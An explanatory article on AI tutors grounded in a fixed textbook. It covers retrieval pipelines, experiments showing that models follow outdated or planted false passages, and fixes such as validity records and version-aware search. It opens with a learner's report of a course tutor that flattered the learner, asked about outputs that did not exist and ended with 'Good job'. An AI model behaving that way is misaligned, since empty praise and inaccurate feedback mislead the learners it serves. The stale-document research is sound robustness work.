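# AI tutors that teach a fast-moving technical field from a fixed text

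## How a textbook-grounded tutor works and where a fixed text fails it

An AI tutor is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that answers a learner's questions in conversation. Many of these tutors are textbook-grounded, meaning that for each question the program looks up passages in one fixed text, such as a textbook or course materials, and instructs the model to base its answer on them. The text stays the same until somebody revises it, but in a field like AI, a test result or a product setting can change within months. The tutor may therefore teach statements that were true when they were written but are false by the time the learner asks.

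eLearning Industry's *An AI Tutor Kept Praising A Failed Experiment* gives a learner's account of course material that had aged in this way. The learner had enrolled in Microsoft's Generative AI Engineering course on Coursera, an online learning platform. One exercise asked for an experiment in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's workbench for building with AI models: change the Temperature setting of the model GPT-4.1 mini, compare the outputs and reflect on the difference. (Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words.) Microsoft had marked the 4.x models for deprecation, that is, for withdrawal, so the learner took the oldest 5.x model on offer. It had no Temperature control, and without one there was no experiment to do.

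The course then required a conversation about the experiment with an AI tutor. The learner told it three times that the exercise had failed. The tutor praised the learner's honesty, asked why the learner had picked a 5.x model, asked what Temperature was supposed to do, and apologised for bringing up a setting that did not apply. Then it asked whether the default output had seemed more consistent, predictable, varied or creative, although the learner had no second output to compare it with. When the learner pointed this out, the tutor praised that answer too and ended the conversation with "Good job". According to the learner, Coursera's support staff replied that the module belonged to Microsoft and that the learner could try the community forum. More than 9,500 people had enrolled in the course.

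This is one angry learner's report. It does not explain how Coursera's tutor works, so the praise may have come from a rigid script, as the learner suspects, and have little to do with retrieved passages. The claim that the material is out of date is easier to believe because other learners describe the same problem. In October 2025, a Coursera reviewer complained that a different Microsoft course did not reflect changes made to an exam in May. In December, another reviewer of that course found that Microsoft had deprecated some of the services in the videos. Neither complaint involved an AI tutor. A tutor adds a new difficulty because, unlike a static page, it can talk a learner through outdated material and congratulate them at the end.

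### From question to cited answer

A textbook-grounded tutor usually relies on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant passages in the text, puts them in the model's prompt, and has the model write an answer from them. Before any learner uses the tutor, a program splits the text into passages, often of a few hundred words. *BLADE* (2026) describes a tutor whose textbooks, slides and readings are split into units that each make sense alone, labelled by topic, learning objective, and chapter or lecture. A second program, an embedding model, then converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. It is trained to give passages with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions, so a paragraph on "test scores" gets a vector close to that of one on "benchmark results" even if the two share no words.

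When a question comes in, the same embedding model converts it into a vector too, and the program compares that vector with the stored ones. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them. For a question q and a passage p,

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖),

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and about 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. The program keeps the few passages with the highest values. A builder can narrow the search first: the campus tutor in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) searches only the course that the student has selected and lets the student restrict it further to one chapter.

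Next, the program combines the tutor's standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the question into a prompt. In *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor*, Happe, Fuchß and colleagues (2025) describe a tutor they built for a programming course for 14- to 16-year-olds. They instruct the model to "ALWAYS and only use the Information in the Knowledgebase" and to take only questions relevant to the course. The model then writes the answer. It can draw on both the retrieved passages and its memory, meaning whatever it learned in training. The instruction discourages the use of memory but doesn't prevent it. The citations are added last. *BLADE*'s tutor attaches textbook excerpts and the relevant moments of lecture recordings so that learners can consult the sources.

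Building such a tutor now takes little programming. OpenAI sells a file search that splits a text, embeds the pieces and retrieves them in a single call. In *Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval*, Jain, Cui and Chen (2025) compared it with GraphRAG, in which a language model first turns the text into a network of people, places and concepts and summarizes its parts. On 3,176 questions about novels, histories, a microbiology textbook and computer science texts, the plain search was better at specific facts. GraphRAG was better at broad themes but used 10 to 20 times the resources. The choice matters less when the book is out of date, because both methods draw on the same text.

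A general chatbot draws on everything it learned in training, so its answers can use another book's notation, introduce a method the course doesn't reach until week nine, or include tangents that, as Jain and colleagues note, may confuse students. Retrieving passages from the course text keeps a tutor closer to the course's own terms and gives it pages to cite. *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (2026) describes a similar benefit, that students get answers that fit their context and curriculum. Happe and colleagues add that teachers can inspect and adjust the material behind the answers, and that adding a module doesn't require retraining the model.

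Some papers claim more for this method than it can deliver. Happe and colleagues write that tying the tutor to its knowledge base "eliminates hallucinations", statements or sources that a model presents as fact without support. Their pilot, with 13 students and teachers, measured whether people accepted the tutor, not how often it was right. Even if the claim were true, the tutor could still give outdated answers, because an answer that repeats an outdated passage has support. *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* credits access to external databases with "ensuring they provide up-to-date accurate information", but this is true only if someone keeps the databases up to date. *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (2026) says more cautiously that RAG makes it possible to update a tutor's knowledge without retraining, and that its benefits depend on the relevance of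 what the search finds, on the task and on how researchers evaluate the result.

### Faithfulness and correctness

A tutor's answer can be judged on faithfulness or correctness. An answer is faithful if it agrees with the retrieved passages, whether or not they are true, and correct if it agrees with the facts at the time the learner asks. As long as the book is right, a faithful answer is also correct, so a builder can check faithfulness and assume correctness. But if a passage is outdated, meaning it was correct when written and no longer is, an answer faithful to it is wrong.

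An experiment by Jain and colleagues, run for another purpose, shows how far a correct answer according to the textbook can differ from the facts. They used KnowShiftQA, a set of 3,005 questions on five secondary-school textbooks. Its creators had deliberately altered facts in the books while keeping the surrounding text consistent. In one book, night-vision goggles detect ultraviolet light instead of infrared, so a question about which light they detect counts "ultraviolet" as right and "infrared" as wrong.

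That scoring makes sense for their purpose. Jain and colleagues wanted to know whether a tutor would follow a new book over what the model had learned in training, so the altered facts stand in for curriculum changes made after that training. But following the book becomes a fault when the book is older than the model's knowledge. The tutor then teaches the book's outdated claims, and can get a question wrong that the model would have answered correctly without the book. The basic pipeline can't distinguish the two cases, because in both the prompt contains a passage that conflicts with what the model learned and an instruction to follow the passage.

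Evaluations can miss the problem for a related reason. In the other half of their study, Jain and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write both the questions and the reference answers from the source texts, and one criterion, faithfulness, was agreement with the reference. If the source text is out of date, the reference answer will be too, and an outdated reply will match it. *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* quotes an 88% accuracy figure for a chatbot in a databases course, which also measures accuracy against the course content. The difference between matching the course content and being correct may matter little in an introduction to databases, much of which holds for years, but it could affect most of a chapter on the current abilities of AI models.

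### A textbook finished in May 2025

Suppose that a university built a tutor on an introduction to AI completed in May 2025. The facts attributed to this imaginary book are real. One chapter defines a benchmark as a set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI systems, and uses ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test made of coloured grids, as its example. Each task shows a few input grids next to the outputs that an unstated rule produces from them, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports a best AI score of 3.0% as of May 14, 2025, shared by two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3. According to the paper, scores below 5% are generally too close to noise to mean much. Each task had been solved by at least two people. The book's sentence, "The best AI systems score 3% on ARC-AGI-2", therefore rested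 on good evidence.

It was out of date by December 2025, when ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, put the best verified commercial model at 37.6%. The highest score for the test in ARC Prize's results table is now 95.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, dated November 17, 2026. A version of the original paper dated January 19, 2026 also still prints the scores of May 14, 2025, though it gives that date in the caption and refers readers to an online leaderboard for newer ones. A retrieval program that extracts one sentence from a book may well omit both the date and the reference to newer scores.

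Meanwhile, the subject grew to include ARC-AGI-3, a test with no worked examples that ARC Prize announced on March 25, 2026. The test-taker enters a series of small games on a 64-by-64 grid, without instructions or a stated goal, and must discover the rules and how to win by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a score based on how few moves a system takes. A system that needs 100 moves for a level with a human baseline of 10 receives (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. The leading models scored under 1% at launch, but that figure was also out of date by September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

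A learner who puts four questions to the university's tutor in December 2026 will run into four different conditions of the text.

| Question | What the book supports | Correct answer in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is a benchmark? (still correct) | A set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing systems | The same |
| What is the best score on ARC-AGI-2? (outdated) | 3% | 95.8% |
| What is ARC-AGI-3? (uncovered) | Nothing | A test made of interactive games without instructions |
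| How do ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 differ? (partly covered) | A description of ARC-AGI-2 only | ARC-AGI-2 sets static puzzles with worked examples; ARC-AGI-3 sets games to explore, and scores economy of action |

The first question shows why the university wanted a book. The definition from 2025 is still good, and a tutor that distrusted every passage of that age would reject it along with the 3%.

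Every part of the pipeline works as designed on the question about the best score. The search finds a sentence that matches the question almost word for word, the model repeats its figure, and the citation leads to the right page. But the learner's answer is more than 90 percentage points off, and they now believe that AI systems can hardly do these puzzles. The similarity formula compares meanings and has no term for time, and the labels that *BLADE* lists for its passages don't include a date.

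The text does not answer questions about ARC-AGI-3. A search that ranks passages will still return its top few unless the builder has set a minimum score, and here those will very likely concern ARC-AGI-2, whose name differs by one character. The tutor might decline to answer, which researchers call abstention, or fall back on the model's memory, which may end before March 2026. It might also extrapolate from the passages and describe a harder set of grid puzzles. A sensible human reader of the book could make the same mistake, because ARC-AGI-2 had deliberately kept its predecessor's format and ARC-AGI-3 was the first major change of format since 2019, according to the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

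The comparison is harder to handle because the book covers only half of it. A tutor can describe ARC-AGI-2 from the text, cite the page, and then describe ARC-AGI-3 in the same tone without a source. A learner who checks the citation will find a real page about the first half. Adding the missing launch figure to the book would not be enough, because the 3% is a share of puzzles solved and the figure of under 1% measures efficiency against people. If the tutor compared them as marks on one scale, the comparison would be wrong even though both numbers are correct.

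## What the tutor does with an outdated passage

The imaginary book of May 2025 gives 3% as the best score on ARC-AGI-2. A model trained a year later may have learned a much higher figure, in which case the passage in the prompt contradicts the model's memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this a context-memory conflict, one of three kinds of knowledge conflict. In another kind, retrieved passages contradict each other, as when a search returns both the old and the revised version of a page. In the third, the model's memory is inconsistent, so it answers a question differently when the wording changes.

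Many experiments on context-memory conflict use invented falsehoods, such as a paragraph with one name swapped for another. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) used statements that were once true. They measured how often an outdated document makes a model give a wrong answer to a question it answers correctly without the document.

### One outdated document

The researchers collected 317 reversals, meaning recommendations or rules that were once correct but that an official source later changed. Of these, 87 were in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. For example, guidelines once recommended beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack that left the heart pumping normally, and later withdrew or narrowed that advice. For each reversal, the researchers prepared a question, the current answer, the old answer, and two documents in the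 same format, one supporting each answer.

A model first answers the question with no document, then answers it again with the outdated document in its prompt. A second model labels each answer as current, old or unclear. (On a sample of 200 answers, its labels matched the human ones 92.5% of the time.) Let E be the set of questions that the model answers correctly with no document, yᵢ* the current answer to question i, and ŷᵢ the model's answer after it reads the outdated document. The poisoning rate is

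P = (1/|E|) · Σ 1[ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ*], summed over the questions in E,

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree.

Suppose a model answers 8 of 10 questions correctly by itself, but gets 5 of those 8 wrong after reading the outdated documents. Its poisoning rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. The rate excludes the 2 questions it got wrong from the start, because the documents didn't cause those errors. A learner still hears those wrong answers, though, and if they stay wrong, only 3 of the 10 questions end with a correct answer.

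The simplest prompt put one line above the question, a heading with the document's year followed by the old recommendation, and didn't tell the model to trust the document. On medical questions, this changed 16 of 53 correct answers (30%) to wrong ones for Llama-8B and 19 of 51 (37%) for Qwen-7B, two small models from Meta and Alibaba that anyone can download. Adding an instruction to follow the document wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge raised the rates to 66% for Llama-8B and 75% for Qwen-7B. For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none. Calling the document "most current" had less effect. Without the instruction, the label raised Qwen-7B's rate to 61% but Llama-8B's only to 34%, and it added almost nothing when the prompt already had the instruction.

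With the instruction in place, the rates varied widely between subjects. Each cell below shows how many of the answers that were right without a document became wrong with one.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 39 of 51 (76%) | 34 of 55 (62%) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 20 of 37 (54%) |
| Qwen-72B | 47 of 55 (85%) | 33 of 54 (61%) | 12 of 48 (25%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
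| Llama-8B | 37 of 56 (66%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 11 of 38 (29%) | 20 of 48 (42%) |
| Llama-70B | 58 of 64 (91%) | 26 of 75 (35%) | 7 of 42 (17%) | 21 of 51 (41%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 74 of 83 (89%) | 12 of 46 (26%) | 2 of 18 (11%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |

Ahmed and colleagues don't name the prompt used for the GPT-5.5 results in the last row, but they report them beside the instructed results. GPT-5.5 therefore probably received the same instruction, so the 89% isn't comparable with the 30% and 37% from the plain prompt. Still, GPT-5.5 had answered 92–100% of the questions correctly by itself, depending on the subject, and knowing the current medical advice did little to protect it from the outdated passages. Size didn't reliably help either, since the larger Qwen and Llama models did worse than the smaller ones in medicine but better in software.

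It is unclear why software resists. The gap matters to anyone applying the study to a course on AI, because the headline figures come from medicine, and the outdated statements in an AI textbook are often of a different kind, such as a score, a price, or the name of the best model.

The same deference to the document helps when the document is current. Ahmed and colleagues replaced the outdated medical documents with current ones and kept the instruction the same. Six Qwen and Llama models then corrected 97–100% of the answers they had got wrong on their own, and changed none of their right answers to wrong ones. A builder who made a model resist documents in general would lose those corrections.

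The poisoning rate also omits part of the problem, since models are least likely to know about recent changes. All twelve models that Ahmed and colleagues compared scored at or near 100% on medical reversals that happened years before training. On recent reversals, their accuracy ranged from 61% for Qwen-7B to 90% for DeepSeek-V3, although those questions may also have been harder. In the run behind the table, Qwen-7B answered 51 of the 87 medical questions correctly by itself, but got 39 of those wrong when given the outdated documents, leaving 12 correct.

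### When the tutor may use only the text

The instruction that doubled the poisoning rates resembles what tutor builders write deliberately. For example, Happe and colleagues instruct their programming tutor to use only its knowledge base. Ahmed and colleagues' instruction told the models what to do in a conflict ("if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation"), whereas a tutor's instruction usually doesn't mention conflicts. But the tutor's instruction is arguably stricter, because it forbids the model from using its prior knowledge, the only other source it has.

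Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested wording much closer to a tutor's. The prompt began "Based ONLY on the following document, answer the question" and told the model not to use prior knowledge. The document was one false sentence, such as one giving the wrong name for a film's director. Across 100 questions, five models followed the false sentence essentially every time. When the prompt instead told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the same sentence in 6% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 12%, Llama 4 Maverick in 51% and DeepSeek V3 in 71%. A tutor told to answer only from its text is therefore likely to repeat an outdated passage, even if its model has learned newer information.

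With no instruction, the GPT, Claude and Gemini models followed a lone false sentence about 98–99% of the time in a larger test of 450 questions, far above the 30% and 37% that Ahmed and colleagues found with their plain prompt. So how often models follow false text without instruction depends heavily on the material and the wording. Jeripity Venkata suggests that coherence explains a similar disagreement between two older experiments. In one, models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. The researchers had swapped a name inside an existing passage, and the rest of the passage still fitted the original name. In the other, the false passages were fluent throughout, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata was interpreting other people's results and didn't vary coherence directly. If the explanation is right, though, a page from an old textbook should also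 be persuasive, because its details were all true at once and so fit together.

How well a model knows a fact also matters, at least once it has given its own answer. When GPT-5.5 answered in one turn and saw the contradicting sentence in a later one, it switched its answer on 95% of obscure facts and 71% of famous ones. A benchmark record set shortly before training ended has had little time to become famous, so a tutor may be more likely to abandon it for the older record in its text.

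### A date of writing and an end of validity

A cautious builder might attach the book's date to every passage and put today's date in the prompt. To test whether this is enough, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources state when the old recommendation stopped applying. For each reversal, they showed four models the old document twice, with the same question and the same two answer choices. They changed only the evaluation date, which is when the question is supposedly asked, so that the document was still valid on one date and had expired by the other.

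A model that handles this well gives the old answer on the first date and the new one on the second. If R is the share of questions on which it gives the old answer, the applicability gap is

G = R(document still valid) − R(document expired).

If a model gives the old answer to 48 of 50 questions while the documents are valid and to 42 of 50 after they expire, its gap is 0.96 − 0.84 = 0.12. A perfect model has a gap of 1. Two further versions of the prompt included an explicit statement of when the old recommendation stopped applying, one as a sentence and the other as a small table.

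| Model | Dates only | End of validity as a sentence | End of validity as a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, Qwen-72B switched from the old answer to the new one on 6 of 50 questions and Llama-70B on 7. With an explicit end of validity, given as either a sentence or a table, Qwen-72B switched on all 50. Llama-70B switched on 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table. The two small models improved much less.

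Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably infer from ordinary dates whether a document still applies. That is fair, but a person would struggle too. A reader can see that a document dated 2019 is seven years older than a question dated 2026, but not whether the advice changed in between. The model has to get that from memory, whereas in the explicit versions it only has to compare two dates.

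Experiments on the models' internals fit this account. For each large model, the researchers took up to 20 questions on which it already switched correctly, and copied its internal state at the evaluation date from the "still valid" prompt into the "expired" one. This moved the model's preference back towards the old answer by 7.82 logits in Llama-70B and 23.08 in Qwen-72B. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and a shift of 7.82 multiplies the odds between two answers by about 2,500. Copying the state at the document's own date, which was identical in both prompts, moved the preference by at most 0.04 logits. The components responsible also took part in ordinary date comparisons and in deciding whether a number passes a threshold, so the models seem to use a general ability to compare, which requires a second value to compare with the first.

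The model scored 50 out of 50, but the new answer was always one of the two options, so it only had to stop choosing the old one. A tutor whose book contains nothing newer must recall the current answer or abstain, and this experiment didn't test either.

Asking a model whether a document is out of date is of limited help. In a separate test, Llama-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When it answered questions under the follow instruction, it still failed on 35 of 53. Qwen-7B mostly labelled the outdated recommendations "uncertain" but still followed them.

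An explicit statement can also be wrong. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had newer models check finished answers that cited internet standards, some of which later standards had replaced. When given a correct line about each standard's status, the models caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so the line wrongly read "in force" for 24 replaced standards. Gemini 3.1 Pro had caught 23 of those 24 from the two texts alone and now caught 1. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. Even the line "no replacement recorded", which was literally true, reduced the number caught. These models were checking answers instead of writing them, but a builder who adds validity statements to a textbook should expect a missing update to do similar harm, because a model can rely on such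 statements too much.

### Ranking newer passages first

Another option is to keep outdated passages out of the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results before the model sees them. It takes the four best matches for a question q and scores each document d as

s = 0.5 · cos(d, q) + 0.5 · r(d) + 0.1 · I(d).

The first term is similarity of meaning. The second, r, is the document's year on a scale from 0 for the oldest in the collection to 1 for the newest. I is 1 if the document contains explicit language about superseding an earlier one. An old document with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.40, while the newest document, with a similarity of 0.7, scores at least 0.35 + 0.50 = 0.85.

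The collection held one current and two outdated documents for each question. With accurate dates, re-ranking lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, and three of the four differences were statistically significant. The rate was still 53% to 61%. Without dates, the reductions were only 1 to 4 points, and in one case the rate rose slightly. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never picked the current document and did worse than plain search.

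A simpler objection is that a tutor with one fixed book has no newer passage to promote. Re-ranking becomes useful once somebody adds updates, but it can then place them above old passages that are still correct. In the formula above, a 2025 benchmark definition with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.45 if it is the oldest passage in the collection, while a passage from the latest update with a similarity of only 0.5 scores 0.75. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) likewise notes that sorting by date can sacrifice relevance, and that a model told to favour recent statements can still pick the wrong value.

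*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on a larger scale, with questions built from real changes to Wikipedia articles. A search engine that ignored dates put an outdated document among its top five results for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. When the engine favoured newer documents, the figure for outdated documents fell to 50%, but the figure for current ones also fell, to 70%.

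An outdated passage makes a model's answers less accurate even when the model also receives the current version. Ouyang and colleagues gave Llama-70B the current date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the newest information. With one current and six irrelevant passages, it answered 92.6% of questions correctly and 4.6% wrongly, and otherwise expressed uncertainty. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, correct answers fell to 79.8% and wrong ones rose to 15.9%. Adding a correction to a textbook therefore only partly fixes the problem if the old page stays in the search index.

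### Newer models and longer passages

The figures from Ahmed and colleagues may not carry over to a tutor. Their documents were one-line recommendations, while a claim in a textbook comes with explanation and qualifications. Most of the detailed results come from open models released in 2024, and the study involved no learners or tutors.

The best check on whether the age of the models matters is *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026). It paired 3,629 questions about dated events with passages written like news reports, one true, one false and one without the answer. For 1,827 of the questions, the events preceded the models' training cutoffs, so the models could have known the answers. One prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge and give the answer it believed correct. Another asked it to verify that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from the passage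 or abstain. Models adopted the false answer more often under the second prompt. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 42.7% to 74.8%, and the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 33.9% to 87.0%. Three other models started near 80% and rose further. Of the false answers that GPT-5.1 newly adopted, 92% replaced correct ones.

The harm seems to come from the priority that the second prompt gave to the passage, not from the check. On 902 questions about later events, Lai and Huang also told five models to put the passage first without checking it. All five adopted more false answers than under the first prompt, and adding a check to the priority instruction reduced the number. For o4-mini the rate was 82.3% under the first prompt, 97.3% with priority alone and 95.6% with priority and a check. The check is limited because it tests whether the passage is relevant, consistent and complete, and a well-written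 false or outdated passage is all three. The verifying prompt also led to fewer correct answers when the passage was true. GPT-5.1's accuracy on true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it abstained.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, found less damage. With an ordinary retrieval prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84.9% of questions correctly from sound context and 63.0% from context that the researchers had altered to mislead it. In the worst case, when the context asserted a popular misconception, its accuracy was 15%. Three Claude models of the 4.5 and 4.6 generations got 76–79% right with altered context. Many of the alterations left other evidence for the right answer in place, which may explain part of the difference from the one-line documents. A textbook sometimes contains similar evidence, such as a hint in a later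 chapter that a figure was about to change.

Even recent models can struggle to tell which version of a rule applies when the documents are longer. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on Bangladesh's customs rules from 1969 to 2025, where official amendments state what they replace and from when. When a question named a date and asked which value was then in force, the best model, GPT-5.2, got 75.3% right with the relevant documents in its prompt. That is well short of the 50 out of 50 that Qwen-72B got when a single clear sentence stated when the information stopped being valid. On 116 questions, the researchers also added a paragraph that stated a wrong version of the rule. No model got more than 27.6% of these right, even with the correct documents in the same prompt. The scores may be unusually low because the scoring was strict about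 dates and the documents mix Bangla with English. Even so, the results don't support the idea that a stronger model will sort out conflicting versions given enough text.

A model also doesn't always include everything relevant from a current document. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to clinical recommendations, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the revised guideline each time. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of its answers and was clinically correct in 91.6%, but it included the whole revision in only 77.9%. Typical faults across the study were a missing condition or the wrong strength of recommendation. The 97–100% that Ahmed and colleagues report for current documents seems to depend on how little each document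 contained.

Together, these experiments are fairly strong evidence that telling a model to give the text priority makes it repeat the text's errors, even when the model is recent or the passage is longer than a line. The size of the effect in a real course is unknown. Most of the newer studies used planted falsehoods, which may never have appeared in a model's training data, whereas an outdated statement was once the standard answer and may appear there many times. Nobody in these studies argued with the model. A learner who has seen a newer figure and objects, as the Coursera learner did about the missing Temperature setting, adds a third source to the conflict.

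### Letting the model's memory overrule the book

If the errors come from giving the text priority, a builder might give priority to the model's memory instead. Lai and Huang tried a prompt that warns of misleading passages and tells the model to prefer its own knowledge. Depending on the model, this prompt restored 82.5–98.9% of the correct answers that the verifying prompt had turned false, and accuracy on true passages differed by less than one point from the first prompt. It therefore works well for events that a model knows about.

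Other methods have larger drawbacks. Chen and colleagues had the model state the answer implied by the context, state its own answer, compare the two, identify the claim behind any conflict, and then decide. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised accuracy on misleading context from 63.0% to 78.1%, but lowered it on sound context from 84.9% to 67.2%. If s is the share of questions with misleading context, the procedure gains 15.1 · s points and loses 17.7 · (1 − s), so it raises overall accuracy only when s exceeds 17.7/32.8, or about 54%. A course whose book misleads that often should replace the book. The procedure also showed no clear gain on passages with shifted dates, the alteration closest to an outdated passage.

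The model's memory can also be outdated. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports large gains from letting a model's knowledge correct wrong facts in its context, but cautions that the evidence doesn't support this where the context is newer than the model. It suggests keeping the answer format there, because it labels remembered statements as memory. That would suit a tutor, since the learner could see which part of an answer came from the course. Even a model trained after a change may default to the old fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) documents cases in which a model could produce the newer fact but gave the older one when simply asked who holds a position now.

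In a fast-moving field, the model will often have no information about a change, and no wording of the prompt can supply a fact that is missing from both the book and the model's training data. Lai and Huang also asked about 1,802 events from after their models' training cutoffs. On their own, the models answered only 1.3–10.0% correctly. Under the prompt that allowed them to use their own knowledge, the models adopted 72% to 94% of the false answers. On a subset of these questions, the warning about misleading passages lowered o4-mini's adoption rate from 82.3% to 75.2%.

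## Keeping the text dated and up to date

When a new fact is in neither the book nor the model, somebody has to notice that the old one is out of date and then add the new one. No author can recheck a whole textbook every month, but most sentences don't need checking that often, so upkeep starts with finding the ones that do.

### Sorting statements by how they age

| Kind of statement | Example | When to check it |
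|---|---|---|
| Definitions and proofs | A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule | At each new edition |
| Dated measurements | The best AI systems score 3% on ARC-AGI-2 | Before each run of the course, and when a major model comes out |
| Statements that something cannot yet be done | AI systems cannot work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it | When a major model comes out |
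| Instructions tied to a product version | Change the Temperature setting of GPT-4.1 mini | Before each run of the course, and when the vendor announces a change |

A reported measurement stays true if the sentence includes its date. "On May 14, 2025, the best score was 3.0%" will still be true in ten years, whereas "the best score is 3%" was false within months. But a tutor may still give the old figure to a learner who asks about the current best, so the author also has to track newer results.

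Claims that something cannot yet be done are harder to find because they often contain no number. In March 2026, the launch results of ARC-AGI-3 would have supported the example in the table. By September, a GPT-6 Astra run that cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize, had refuted it. Searching the text for "cannot", "no system", "still" and "so far" will find many such claims, but the author also has to check the arguments that rest on them.

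Learners tend to notice when a product instruction is out of date, as the Coursera learner did, but they get no such sign when a score is out of date.

It is tempting to skip the sorting and let a program treat every passage as less reliable with age. Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposes a search score in which one component, freshness, halves every 30 days by default:

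freshness = 2^(−age in days / 30).

A passage's freshness falls to about 0.0002 after a year, even if the passage is a definition. The whole method put the right passage first for 62% of test questions, compared with 31% for plain similarity search, but the test used artificial policy documents in several versions, where favouring the newest makes sense. Xu's design stores a half-life with each passage, so a builder could give definitions a very long one, but would still need to sort them from the other passages.

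### A validity record

For each perishable statement, the author then records when it held, what replaced it and where the evidence is. The author also has to specify which score is meant, because the "best score" on ARC-AGI-2 could be any of several figures. The 37.6% from December 2025 was the score of the top commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5. ARC Prize (2025) had a separate listing for the best system that refines a model's answers, and reported that the winner of its programming contest scored 24% on a different, private set of puzzles. Two months later, *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reported a verified 72.9% for a solver that generates many candidate answers and has a model judge them. The best single commercial model at that time scored about 54%.

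| Score | What it describes | Known to hold on | Known to be replaced by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | Best AI system of any kind (o3-mini and o3) | May 14, 2025 | December 2025 (37.6%) | Chollet and colleagues |
| 37.6% | Best single commercial model (Claude Opus 4.5) | December 2025 | February 3, 2026 (about 54%) | ARC Prize |
| 72.9% | Best system of any kind (Land's solver, $38.99 per task) | February 3, 2026 | November 17, 2026 (95.8%) | Land |
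| 95.8% | Best system of any kind (GPT-6.2) | November 17, 2026 | No replacement found in December 2026 | ARC Prize's results table |

The dates are those of published figures, so each change happened at some point between two of them. The 3% may have stopped being the best figure well before December 2025. An author can safely write "no longer the best by December 2025", but "valid until December 2025" claims more than the evidence supports.

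The last row includes the date of the check because a blank cell could mean either that the score still stands or that nobody has looked since. The difference matters because, as Shah and colleagues found, a wrong "in force" label can keep models from detecting a replacement they would otherwise detect.

The tutor can use the record only if it is in the prompt. The simplest way to include it is to put a sentence generated from the record next to the old claim, such as "This was the best score on May 14, 2025, and had been beaten by December 2025." In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, large models handled such explicit statements almost perfectly but small models did not, so it is safer to keep expired passages out of the search results as well.

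### Why similarity search mixes up versions

The sentences "The best score on ARC-AGI-2 is 3%" and "The best score on ARC-AGI-2 is 95.8%" differ only in a number. The question "What is the best score on ARC-AGI-2?" contains neither number, so it matches both about equally well.

Comparing the two sentences doesn't help much either. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, measured the cosine similarity of 98 pairs of statements. The 22 pairs that contradicted each other averaged 0.81, and the 32 that said the same thing in other words averaged 0.80. A contradiction may change only one value, while a paraphrase can change most of the words. With so few pairs, the 0.01 gap means little, but a program that updates facts automatically would need paraphrases to score much higher than contradictions. Even at the best threshold Yadav found, a third of the pairs accepted as duplicates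 were something else.

### Searching within one version

Version-aware retrieval adds the missing information as labels. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) describes a system for software manuals and similar documents that exist in many versions. Before anyone asks a question, the system labels every passage with its document and version, puts the versions in order, and has a language model describe what changed from each version to the next. A language model then classifies each question as being about the content of a version, the list of versions or a change between them. For a question about content, the system searches only the passages from the right version.

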